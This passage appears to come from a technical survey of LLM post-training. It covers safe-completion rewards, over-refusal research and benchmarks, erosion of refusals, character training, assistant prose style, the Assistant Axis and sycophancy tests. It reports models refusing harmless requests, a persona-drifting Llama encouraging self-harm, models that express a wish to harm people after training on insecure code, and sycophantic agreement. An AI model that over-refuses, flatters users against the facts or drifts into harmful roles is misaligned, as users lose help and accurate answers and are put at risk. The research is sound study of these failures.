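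That reward kept the decision binary. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two questions about setting off fireworks that asked for the same technical details in slightly different tones. It treated one as ordinary engineering and answered in full, but treated the other as a question about weapons and refused in a single line. Since the information was the same, at least one of these responses must have been wrong. In a field like virology, developers who use a binary rule must either turn away students and researchers or risk giving detailed instructions to someone dangerous.

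### Rewarding safe help instead of refusal

OpenAI's next method, safe-completions, arrived with GPT-5 in August 2025. It judges the safety of the answer rather than the apparent intent of the prompt. The SFT stage works as in deliberative alignment, but the model now learns to choose among three response modes:

- **Direct answer:** full help, when the request is harmless.
- **Safe-completion:** general guidance without operational detail, when the policy restricts the subject but doesn't rule it out.
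- **Refusal with redirection:** a polite refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives, when even partial help would be unsafe.

OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity. Previously, the model was supposed to refuse any prompt that came too close to asking for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new policy, refusal depends on whether the answer would make the harm materially easier to carry out, so the model may describe in general terms how car thieves operate. If a user states an intention to do harm, the model should withhold even information that it would otherwise give.

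In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores the answer's safety s from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness h on the same scale. The final reward is their product:

r = h × s

A model can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining its refusal and suggesting alternatives. The table uses invented scores to show how this might work for a risky request.

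| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full but unsafe answer | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Safe partial help | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

If the model were rewarded only for refusing, a bare refusal would score highest and the model would have no incentive to find a better response. When the reward is the product, safe partial help scores clearly higher than a bare refusal.

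One drawback of the product is that a bare refusal earns only slightly more than an unsafe answer. If the three answers start out equally likely, the formula for the optimum in the previous section gives 88% for partial help, 7% for the refusal and 4% for the unsafe answer at β = 5. A reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for anything else would leave the unsafe answer below 1%. Increasing the optimization pressure to β = 20 nearly eliminates the unsafe answer under either reward. The product can also favor borderline answers, since one that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety earns 0.63, more than the fully safe answer in the table. The method therefore depends on a safety score that falls steeply as violations get worse.

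To isolate the effect of the new training, OpenAI made two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. It ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each, and had a reasoning model grade the answers. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on clearly benign or clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful than the other version's safe answers on benign and dual-use prompts, and scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on malicious prompts, on a four-point scale.

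That last gain comes partly from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a response with safety advice 2, so a model can score higher by adding advice to its refusals, whether or not anyone wants it. The safe-completion version also did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe.

Their human evaluation is more convincing, because the reviewers judged safety without seeing OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, they rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%.

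The difference between the released models was larger. GPT-5 Thinking was nine percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts, but it was also a stronger model with different training data. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

### Why models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives the example of "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. Llama 2 replied that it could not explain how to harm any living being, including a Python process. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who had only expressed pride in being Jewish, because its reply might seem discriminatory.

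Xue and colleagues trace such mistakes to the training examples. A request for help with a fake testimonial video also contains harmless phrases, "can you help me" and "create a video". Training raises the probability of a refusal given the whole prompt, without identifying which words made it harmful, so the harmless words can become cues for refusal too.

To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and leave the rest as close to the original as possible. They then tried these prompts on a version of Llama 3 that someone had modified to refuse very little. It refused 3.6% of them before safety training and all of them after SFT on refusals alone. When training put four fifths of the weight on harmless examples, it still refused 71%. When GPT-4o reworded the prompts to be much less like the originals, the rate fell to 45%.

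The harmless examples in that run came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and few of them resembled the harmful prompts. In another comparison, the model trained with about 22,000 Alpaca examples refused 96% of the mathematics problems in GSM8K. When Xue and colleagues replaced the Alpaca examples with 248 examples based on the cleaned-up prompts, the model refused 1% of the problems.

The matched examples only partly solve the problem. On OR-Bench's hard set, which contains harmless prompts that look risky, they lowered the refusal rate from nearly 100% to 59%, but it had been 17% before safety training. They also weakened protection somewhat, as the model complied with 2% to 8% of harmful prompts on three tests, compared with at most 1.4% after training with Alpaca. Commercial assistants don't refuse arithmetic, so these experiments are better evidence that the mechanism exists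 than of how large its effect usually is.

Models can still refuse risky-looking prompts even when the training data correctly pairs such prompts with helpful answers. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains this in terms of gradients, which determine how each example changes the model's parameters.

For a harmless prompt that looks risky, let g_help be the gradient of the loss when the target is a helpful answer, and g_refuse the gradient when the target is a refusal. Let g_harm be the combined gradient from the harmful prompts. One training step on the harmful prompts, with learning rate η, changes the log-odds of refusing the harmless prompt by approximately

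η × (g_harm · g_refuse − g_harm · g_help)

Here the dot product measures how much two gradients point in the same direction. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, g_harm was more similar to g_refuse than to g_help, so learning to refuse harmful prompts also made the model more likely to refuse the harmless prompt. The gradients from different harmful prompts were also similar, so their effects added up. This was probably because their target answers were nearly the same, whereas gradients from helpful answers varied more.

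Chen and colleagues also plotted the model's internal representations of harmful and risky-looking prompts. The two groups were separate at layer 13 but overlapped more and more in deeper layers. This is weaker evidence, since a plot that compresses thousands of dimensions into a few can hide a difference that the model still uses. They propose removing the part of each risky-looking example's update that lies along the directions shared by refusals, and training the model to keep the two groups apart. If Chen, Xue and their colleagues are right, much over-refusal comes from the choice of examples and how their updates interact, and developers can change both without giving up refusals of harmful requests.

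### Two kinds of error

A model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer, so a test of refusals has to count mistakes in both directions. Al Hasan and Biswas define two rates:

over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)

harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful prompt)

They measured both for 21 open-weight models, using other language models as judges. They report over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70% on OR-Bench, although their detailed results include lower rates, such as 0.04% for Mistral-7B. Four models show how differently the two errors can combine.

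| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all the models, how often a model refused harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated (−0.03) with how often it complied with harmful ones.

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) found what looks like the opposite. It tested 24 models on newly generated prompts, and the models that responded safely to more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.84). The Qwen 3.5 models responded safely to 98–99% of harmful prompts but answered only 78–84% of harmless ones. Gemini 3 answered every harmless prompt but responded safely to 55.5% of harmful ones.

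Both results can hold if models differ in how readily they refuse and in how well they tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose a model gives each prompt a risk score and refuses when the score passes a threshold t. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless prompts and on d for harmful ones. A lower t means the model refuses more readily, and a larger d means it is better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. If Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, the over-refusal rate is 1 − Φ(t) and the harmful compliance rate is Φ(t − d).

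| Imaginary model | d | t | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor judgment, strict | 2 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| Poor judgment, lenient | 2 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| Good judgment, strict | 4 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Good judgment, lenient | 4 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 6.7% |

When two models have equally good judgment, the stricter one always refuses more harmless requests and answers fewer harmful ones. Better judgment reduces both kinds of error. Across all four imaginary models, the correlation between the two error rates is only −0.15, because the differences in judgment largely hide the trade-off.

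The audit covers models with very different levels of judgment. Airavata does badly on both measures and Qwen-2.5-7B does well on both, which offsets the trade-off between Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B. The audit's harmful prompts were also too easy to show differences between many of the models, and nearly half had harmful compliance rates below 1% on OR-Bench. Its two judges agreed closely on over-refusal (r = 0.99) but poorly on harmful compliance (r = 0.36), and noise in a measurement pulls correlations towards zero. SSP-Bench is weighted towards prompts on which models disagree, and these are likely to lie near the threshold, where strictness matters most. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

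SSP-Bench reports conflicting safety scores for Gemma-3-27B, 85.5% in its main results and 13.5% in an appendix comparing judges. Using the lower score would probably strengthen the correlation, since the model answered 99.7% of the harmless prompts.

Even in SSP-Bench, some models did well on both harmful and harmless prompts. GPT-5 responded safely to 96.9% of harmful prompts and answered 92.8% of harmless ones, and Claude 4.5 scored 93.2% and 96.8%. Making a given model more or less strict can trade one kind of error for the other, but better training can reduce both.

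Averages also hide large differences between subjects. In SSP-Bench, models refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about hate and discrimination but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. In the audit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a test about social groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Al Hasan and Biswas found weaker protection against attacks on disabled people. The highest rate of harmful compliance for any group was 9%, by Airavata on prompts about mental disability. They suspect that safety datasets focus on the most publicly prominent kinds of abuse. If so, this imbalance leaves some groups less protected and makes models more likely to refuse harmless prompts about others.

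### Over-refusal in current models

Most of the audited models came out before 2025. Among the newer models in SSP-Bench, GPT-5 refused 7.2% of harmless prompts, Claude 4.5 refused 3.2%, Grok 4 refused 0.4%, and Gemini 3 refused none.

Companies report much lower rates in their system cards, the documents they publish with new models. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a review on the forum LessWrong, Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests in Anthropic's tests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Most of Opus 4.5's refusals were on sensitive subjects such as chemical weapons and cybersecurity.

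Anthropic's 2026 system cards report how often its models refuse harmless requests. In June, Anthropic described this rate as very low for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. In July, it placed Opus 5 among the recent models with the lowest rates. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that on coding tasks related to cybersecurity, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but refused more harmless ones too, as one would expect from a stricter threshold.

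These rates depend heavily on the prompts. On *RefusalBench*, a public leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 33% of the prompts classed as benign, more than a hundred times the rate in its system card. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 4% and Grok 4.20 refused 3%. A company's average over mostly easy requests is a poor predictor of how often its model will refuse a user whose work is close to a restricted subject.

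Separate models called classifiers may also screen conversations, and they can block a request regardless of what the assistant would have done. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its safeguards passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one general index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

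*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic reported fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, though the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Developers can adjust a classifier without retraining the assistant, so such blocks are easier to undo than refusals trained into the model.

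### How later training erodes refusal

Refusals can also become less frequent when a developer trains the model further on something else. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) measured the drop by subtracting the refusal rate after a later stage from the rate after SFT. It also tested whether the drop depends on the data the model was trained on just before post-training.

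Researchers made several copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been trained on about 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. They then gave all the copies the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals. Afterward, the web and safety copies differed by only about one percentage point in refusal, instruction following and general capability.

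Lu and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to teach both copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy. The web copy's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by 16.9 percentage points, while the safety copy's fell by 6.1. DPO on general preference data caused larger drops, of 32.2 and 24.0 points respectively.

Training a model on arithmetic can change its refusals, because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts. The formula for the optimum does not include this effect. In the formula, a reward for correct arithmetic leaves refusals unchanged, because all responses to a harmful prompt get the same reward. The KL penalty offers limited protection, because it measures change only on the prompts used in training. A developer who adds a new skill therefore needs to test refusals again, even if the skill has nothing to do with safety.

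The order of the training text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same web and safety text in opposite orders. Under DPO, the refusal score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell 2.6 points for the copy trained on the safety text last and 12.7 points for the copy trained on it first. Another copy, trained on discussions of how models ought to behave, gained little protection, even though those discussions contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text.

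It is unclear how much of this applies to large commercial models. The overall protection under DPO fell from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when the same 500 million tokens followed 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and made up a much smaller share of the total. The safety copy also refused more harmless prompts on OR-Bench, and a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The safety text seems to have preserved a general readiness to refuse without making the model better at deciding when to refuse.

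## Setting the assistant's character and manner

In most conversations, the question of refusing never arises, and users mainly notice how the assistant talks, including how warm it is, whether it jokes and how long its answers are. Developers choose some of these traits deliberately, in what they call character training. The rest come from examples and comparisons that developers collected for other reasons, and include some traits that nobody wanted.

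### Training a personality

Anthropic added character training in 2024 with Claude 3, hoping to give the model traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products* quotes an outline of the method from Amanda Askell, a lead researcher on Claude's character. Researchers write short or long descriptions of the traits. The model then makes up user messages relevant to a trait, writes replies to them, and ranks the replies by how well they fit the trait. Training then proceeds much as in Constitutional AI. Contractors don't compare the replies, but people choose the traits and closely check how each one changes the model's behaviour. Much of the remaining work is filtering the data, for example to remove stock phrases like "Certainly".

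Anthropic hasn't published the full procedure. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built the first open version and tried it on three small models that were already assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They wrote eleven constitutions, each with about ten first-person statements, for characters ranging from loving and humorous to sycophantic and malicious.

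In the first stage, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution as a system prompt and answers a set of prompts in character. The small model answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then treats the in-character answers as preferred and the ordinary ones as rejected. The weight on the KL penalty is 0.1, or β = 10 in the terms used here. DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answers, so Maiya and colleagues also add a small SFT term on those answers, which should limit the drop.

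In the second stage, the small model writes its own training data. It produces 10,000 reflections on its character, such as a long encyclopedia entry about itself, and 2,000 conversations in which it writes both sides. SFT on these texts fills in details that the constitution left out. For instance, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

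The training changed manner more than content. Asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama replied only that it couldn't help. The sarcastic version guessed that the user was planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the caring version gently suggested healthier approaches, but both still declined. The new characters also persisted. In one test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model continued after the user said "Tell me more". A classifier's F1 score for recognizing the intended character (1 is perfect) was between 0.66 and 0.84 for models that had only been through DPO, and between 0.86 and 0.95 after the second stage.

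Maiya and colleagues report that benign characters cause the models no loss of general ability, but their own figures are mixed. TruthfulQA tests whether a model chooses true answers over popular misconceptions. Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a character meant to be candid and tell hard truths, and to 47.4% with the loving one. However, its score on a test of common sense rose by more than ten points, and Gemma's TruthfulQA scores rose slightly. The evaluation is also weakened by its reliance on GLM 4.5 Air, which both supplied the preferred answers and judged several of the results.

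### Constitutions and model specs

The largest companies now publish documents that set out how their assistants should behave. OpenAI released its Model Spec in 2024. Anthropic's current constitution, published in January 2026, describes Claude's character and values and explains the reasons for them. Askell says Anthropic uses the document in supervised training.

Such documents help outsiders distinguish a failure of training from a deliberate choice. If an assistant buries its answers in warnings, for example, a reader can check whether its developer wanted that. Outsiders have a harder time finding out how much effort the developer put into making the model comply. Lambert points out that two companies with similar goals can end up with very different assistants if one works hard to follow a mediocre document and the other makes little effort to follow an excellent one.

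Anthropic trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically, according to a short post on its *persona selection model*. A few sentences in a constitution can change the balance between warmth and bluntness. In the experiments by Maiya and colleagues, the candid and loving characters both made Llama less arrogant, but the candid version also became more focused on ethics and less sycophantic, while the loving version became gentler and more contemplative. OpenAI got this balance wrong in 2025 and rolled back an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. The next section discusses that episode and an experiment on warmth.

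### How an assistant's prose differs from a base model's

The best-known comparison is *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, including academic papers, fiction, news and television scripts. They had six models continue the first passage for another 500 words in the same style, then compared the result with the human author's second passage on 66 features of grammar, vocabulary and rhetoric. Four of the models were the base and assistant versions of Llama 3 in two sizes, and the other two were GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini.

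The base models used most features at rates close to the human ones, while the assistants' rates differed sharply. GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". It used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) 2.1 times as often, and the passive without a named agent about half as often. The Llama assistants also tended to write dense, noun-heavy sentences, and the larger models were no closer to human style than the smaller ones.

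The assistants' vocabulary had shifted too. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. The assistants used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did. The base models' most overused words were mostly names, because these models tend to repeat themselves. One text by the smaller Llama base model contained "Deborah" 308 times.

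*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* found that a simple statistical classifier was roughly 93% to 98% accurate at telling an assistant's writing from a person's, but only about 75% accurate for the Llama base models. It also found that a base model, Llama 3.1, matched human style best overall.

The base model can produce all of these grammatical constructions, but it lacks the assistant's strong preference for them. The same is probably true of most of the vocabulary, since the words come from the pretraining text. Many of them are unremarkable in fiction, but they stand out because the assistant uses them in every genre, even when it is given 500 words of someone else's writing and told to continue in that style.

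*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared how older base models and newer assistants wrote opening paragraphs for *New York Times* stories. The newer models tended to leave out names, dates and measurements and to add modifiers and paired nouns, which lengthened the text without adding much information. But the two groups also differed in age, size and the prompts they received, so tuning may explain only part of the difference.

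### Do raters like these words?

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether preference training causes models to overuse certain words. They gave the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. Per million words, "underscore" rose from 4.3 uses in the base model to 124.9 in the assistant, and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2. The largest increase was for "nuanced", at 8,342%, but that percentage is unreliable because the base model used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words. The assistant used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did.

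Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like such words. The assistant wrote many versions of the same abstracts, and they picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of the suspect words and the other had few. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. In the 4,039 comparisons left after they removed careless responses, participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

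That preference is tiny, but the formula for the optimum shows how training could magnify it. A split of 52.4 to 47.6 corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1 points. If the two versions start equally likely, the preferred one has a probability of 72% at the optimum when β = 10 and 99% when β = 50. Real training may not reach the optimum, and the pairs were chosen to differ as much as possible.

However, raters chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. Perhaps these participants had learned to associate the word with AI, but something other than raters' taste may have caused the increase.

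SFT is an obvious candidate. Juzek and Ward set it aside because it wasn't known to cause overuse of words, but Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to reconsider it in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They followed Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 through each stage of post-training and measured how the two models' answers to the same prompts differed from each other. Many differences in stock openings and closings and in headers became pronounced during SFT. Preference training and verifiable-reward training then widened these differences but narrowed others, such as how heavily each model used lists.

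Qiu and colleagues compared the two models with each other, not with human writers, so their result doesn't establish where "nuanced" came from. It does show that imitation can give a model distinctive mannerisms before raters' preferences play any role. Across 18 current models, stock openings and closings distinguished the models most clearly. The average mismatch between openings was 0.07 for answers from the same model, 0.32 for answers from different models, and 0.36 for randomly paired answers.

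Post-training can also remove a mannerism. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) had the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B write essays on ten topics. The base model used four em dashes in about 8,200 words, and the assistant used none in about 9,200. Formatting marks such as headings and bold text fell from 28 to 5. Four dashes are weak evidence, but the result is a reason not to assume that every familiar sign of AI writing comes from post-training.

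The "not X, but Y" construction is a similar case. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes its overuse mainly to RLHF but acknowledges that this is an inference, because the study didn't compare assistants with base models. *Not X, but When* (2026) measured a related construction in Mandarin. Commercial models used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 for people. Ten of twelve open models, a mix of base models and models after SFT or DPO, used it less than 0.5 times. Ordinary SFT and DPO evidently don't always cause overuse, so it probably depends on something particular to the commercial models, such as their data or later training.

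### Why answers grew longer

In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert shows how preference training changes the shape of an answer. He asked Tülu 3 70B "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" after SFT and again after DPO. The first answer is four paragraphs of plain prose. The second contains similar information but is much longer, with a numbered list of five points, bold labels, a list of applications and a list of challenges. The answer got longer even though the Allen Institute had used a version of DPO designed to control length.

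Users and raters often like longer answers, which can seem more thorough and trustworthy to someone reading quickly. Preferences vary, but a reward model learns the average one, and optimization exaggerates it, as in the earlier example of the polite answer. Answers can therefore grow longer even if no rater asked for more words. Lists and bold text can become more common in the same way.

The bias also affected evaluation. Around 2023 and 2024, many papers reported that small models had matched or beaten GPT-4 on tests such as AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges the answers. The gains mostly did not carry over to Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and few people ended up using the models. AlpacaEval and another test, WildBench, now correct their scores for length.

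Longer answers can still be better. Starling Beta, a small model from March 2024, wrote longer answers after preference training and rose ten places on Arena. Problems arise when developers pursue chat scores at the expense of other abilities. Alibaba's developers reported in 2023 that, for the first Qwen models, DPO improved human ratings but lowered benchmark scores. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute passed over the versions with the highest chat scores and released one that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning.

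### Why newer models can be hard to read

Verifiable-reward training may have the opposite effect and make prose too compressed. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) studied 14 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, in chats, coding sessions and student-style essays. It counted constructions that psychologists have linked to slow or difficult reading. These include long stacks of nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator"), nouns turned into verbs ("calendar it") and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living subject ("this asymmetry bites").

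All nine leading models used more of these lifeless subjects and more rare word combinations than human writers did. To check that the topics weren't responsible, Clark and colleagues translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. Most of the difficult features became less common. This alone would prove little, because machine translation tends to smooth out anyone's prose. But the change in rare word combinations was small or absent for Llama and the Olmo base model, and larger for the Olmo assistant. For the Olmo reasoning model, it was as large as for the leading models.

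Their explanation is that a program checking a mathematical answer or a piece of code doesn't test whether the text is easy to follow, while limits on length reward saying more in fewer words. They tested part of this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Most of the sentences had a longer and a shorter form, for example with or without "that". Reinforcement learning rewarded correct sentences and penalized length.

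Without a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point, even a small length penalty made it leave out an optional "that" almost every time, whereas people vary their choice with the context. The habit spread to other phrases with an optional "that" which had not appeared in training, but to only one of four unrelated constructions. Adding a KL penalty made the shift more gradual. Without either penalty, repeated runs ended up using the shorter form anywhere from never to always, so chance differences in training were enough to create a strong habit.

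This was a small model on an artificial task, so it shows that the mechanism is possible, not that it explains Claude or GPT. The problem also looks fixable, since Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons.

### Is RLHF "just style"?

Lambert argues that style is part of what makes an answer valuable, in reply to critics who dismiss RLHF as "just style transfer", meaning that it changes little beyond how a model presents information. A new telling of familiar material can become a bestseller, as *Sapiens* did, because it gives readers something earlier versions didn't. He also thinks the Llama 3 assistants scored highly on Arena because they were more succinct and clever than other models of the time, and argues that a more enjoyable model is worth having in itself.

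The work on difficult prose supports the first part of this argument, since a correct answer is of little use to a reader who can't follow it. Arena scores are weaker support, because they measure what people liked, not whether they were better informed. In the experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4o strongly preferred a model trained for style over one that solved three times as many mathematics problems. Style strongly affects how people and models judge an answer, so it should be taken seriously, but those judgments shouldn't be treated as a measure of accuracy.

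### The Assistant among other characters

If a base model can write many characters, it should be possible to locate the assistant's character among them. In January 2026, Anthropic reported an attempt to do this in three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers told each model to play 275 character types, such as an editor, a jester, an oracle and a ghost, and recorded its internal activations as it answered questions. They averaged the activations for each character into one vector, or list of numbers, and looked for the direction along which the vectors differed most.

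In all three models, this direction separated characters that resemble the usual assistant, such as consultants, analysts and evaluators, from ones like ghosts, hermits and bohemians. The researchers called it the Assistant Axis and defined it as

v = (average activation as the Assistant) − (average activation across the other characters)

When the researchers pushed the models' activations towards the Assistant end of this axis, the models resisted requests to play a role. Pushing the activations the other way made the models more willing to take on other identities, and some invented human names and careers. With a strong enough push, they sometimes wrote in a mystical, theatrical style whatever the prompt. When the researchers instead just kept the activations within their normal range, the models gave about half as many harmful answers to 1,100 attempts to bypass their safeguards, and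 did no worse on capability tests.

Post-training had given these models a default character but had not fixed them firmly in it. They drifted along the axis by themselves, staying close to the Assistant in simulated conversations about coding but moving away when users disclosed emotional troubles, pressed them about their own nature, or asked for a specific authorial voice. In one conversation, Llama gradually took on the role of a distressed user's romantic partner and eventually encouraged thoughts of self-harm.

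The researchers also examined the base versions of some of the models and found a very similar axis, which was already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. This is good evidence that post-training builds the assistant's character on a contrast the base model has learned.

It fits the persona selection view, which Marks and colleagues also use to explain why narrow training can have broad effects. On their account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant. If the model learns to give answer y to prompt x, it shifts towards the kinds of character who would say y in that situation. In the language of probability,

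P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

Suppose a model starts with a 90% probability of playing a careful programmer and a 10% probability of playing a malicious one, and that the malicious one is ten times as likely to write insecure code when asked for ordinary code. Training on one insecure example raises the probability of the malicious programmer to 53%, and a second raises it to 92%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would be equally likely to supply it, and the probabilities wouldn't change. The numbers are invented and training doesn't actually perform this calculation, but experiments show the same pattern. Models trained to write insecure code in reply to simple requests later expressed a wish to harm people, while models whose training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code did not.

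The view also explains some human traits that no developer would have tried to teach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Character training seems to generalize similarly. Maiya and colleagues listed only the traits they wanted in their constitutions, yet the models also became less likely to show the opposite traits.

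The axis in the base models is only limited evidence that the Assistant's character predates post-training. Recent base models have often been trained on assistant-like text, so some of the contrast may come from earlier assistants rather than from human therapists and coaches. The main direction of variation also depends on which 275 characters the researchers chose. Even if the direction existed beforehand, post-training could still have added traits that it doesn't capture. Marks and colleagues leave open how completely the Assistant's character explains a model's behavior, and whether a model could have aims of its own behind that character.

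They accept that behaviour very unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against their view. The compressed prose of the newest models may be an example. Each of its constructions occurs in human writing, but it is hard to think of a character in the pretraining text who combines them so often. If verifiable-reward training produced that style, it did so mainly by rewarding correct, economical answers, not by selecting a character.

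## Testing whether the assistant still contradicts the user

A friendly assistant can still tell users that they are wrong. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even though it is false. Preference training could encourage sycophancy because raters may like answers that agree with them. Training a model to have a warm character could also encourage it, even without raters.

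### Asking the same question twice

The basic test asks a factual question in two versions. One is "What is the capital of France?", and the other adds "I think the answer is London." The measure is then

sycophancy effect = error rate with the wrong belief − error rate without it

Subtracting one error rate from the other separates sycophancy from ignorance. A model that doesn't know the capital gets both versions of the question wrong. The question then adds equally to both error rates and cancels out, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) explain in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

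Other tests apply the pressure later or drop the factual question. In SycEval, the model answers first, and the user then objects with increasing force, ending with a citation. The score is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. In an opinion test by Perez and colleagues, users describe themselves and their views, then ask which of two positions the model supports. A model that ignored the description would agree with the user about half the time. ELEPHANT uses requests for personal advice, including Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. It measures whether the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

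Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) therefore first labels each of the user's claims, for example as valid, contested or invalid. It counts only inappropriate agreement, where the claim needed correction and the model failed to challenge it. As with refusals, a full test also has to count the opposite error, contradicting users who are right.

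### When preference training increases agreement

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that they think it does. It doesn't, but the starting model sometimes agrees. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove when preference training will make agreement more common. Their proof starts from the formula for the optimal trained model, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr) and divides by Z, the sum of these products over all answers.

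Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects them. Write E₀ for an average over the starting model's answers. The share of agreeing answers is E₀(A) before training and E₀(A e^(βr)) / Z afterwards, and Z is simply E₀(e^(βr)). Subtracting one share from the other gives

change in agreement = [E₀(A e^(βr)) − E₀(A) E₀(e^(βr))] / Z = Cov₀(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov₀ is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Because Z is always positive, agreement grows exactly when it tends to come with a higher exponential reward weight among the starting model's own answers.

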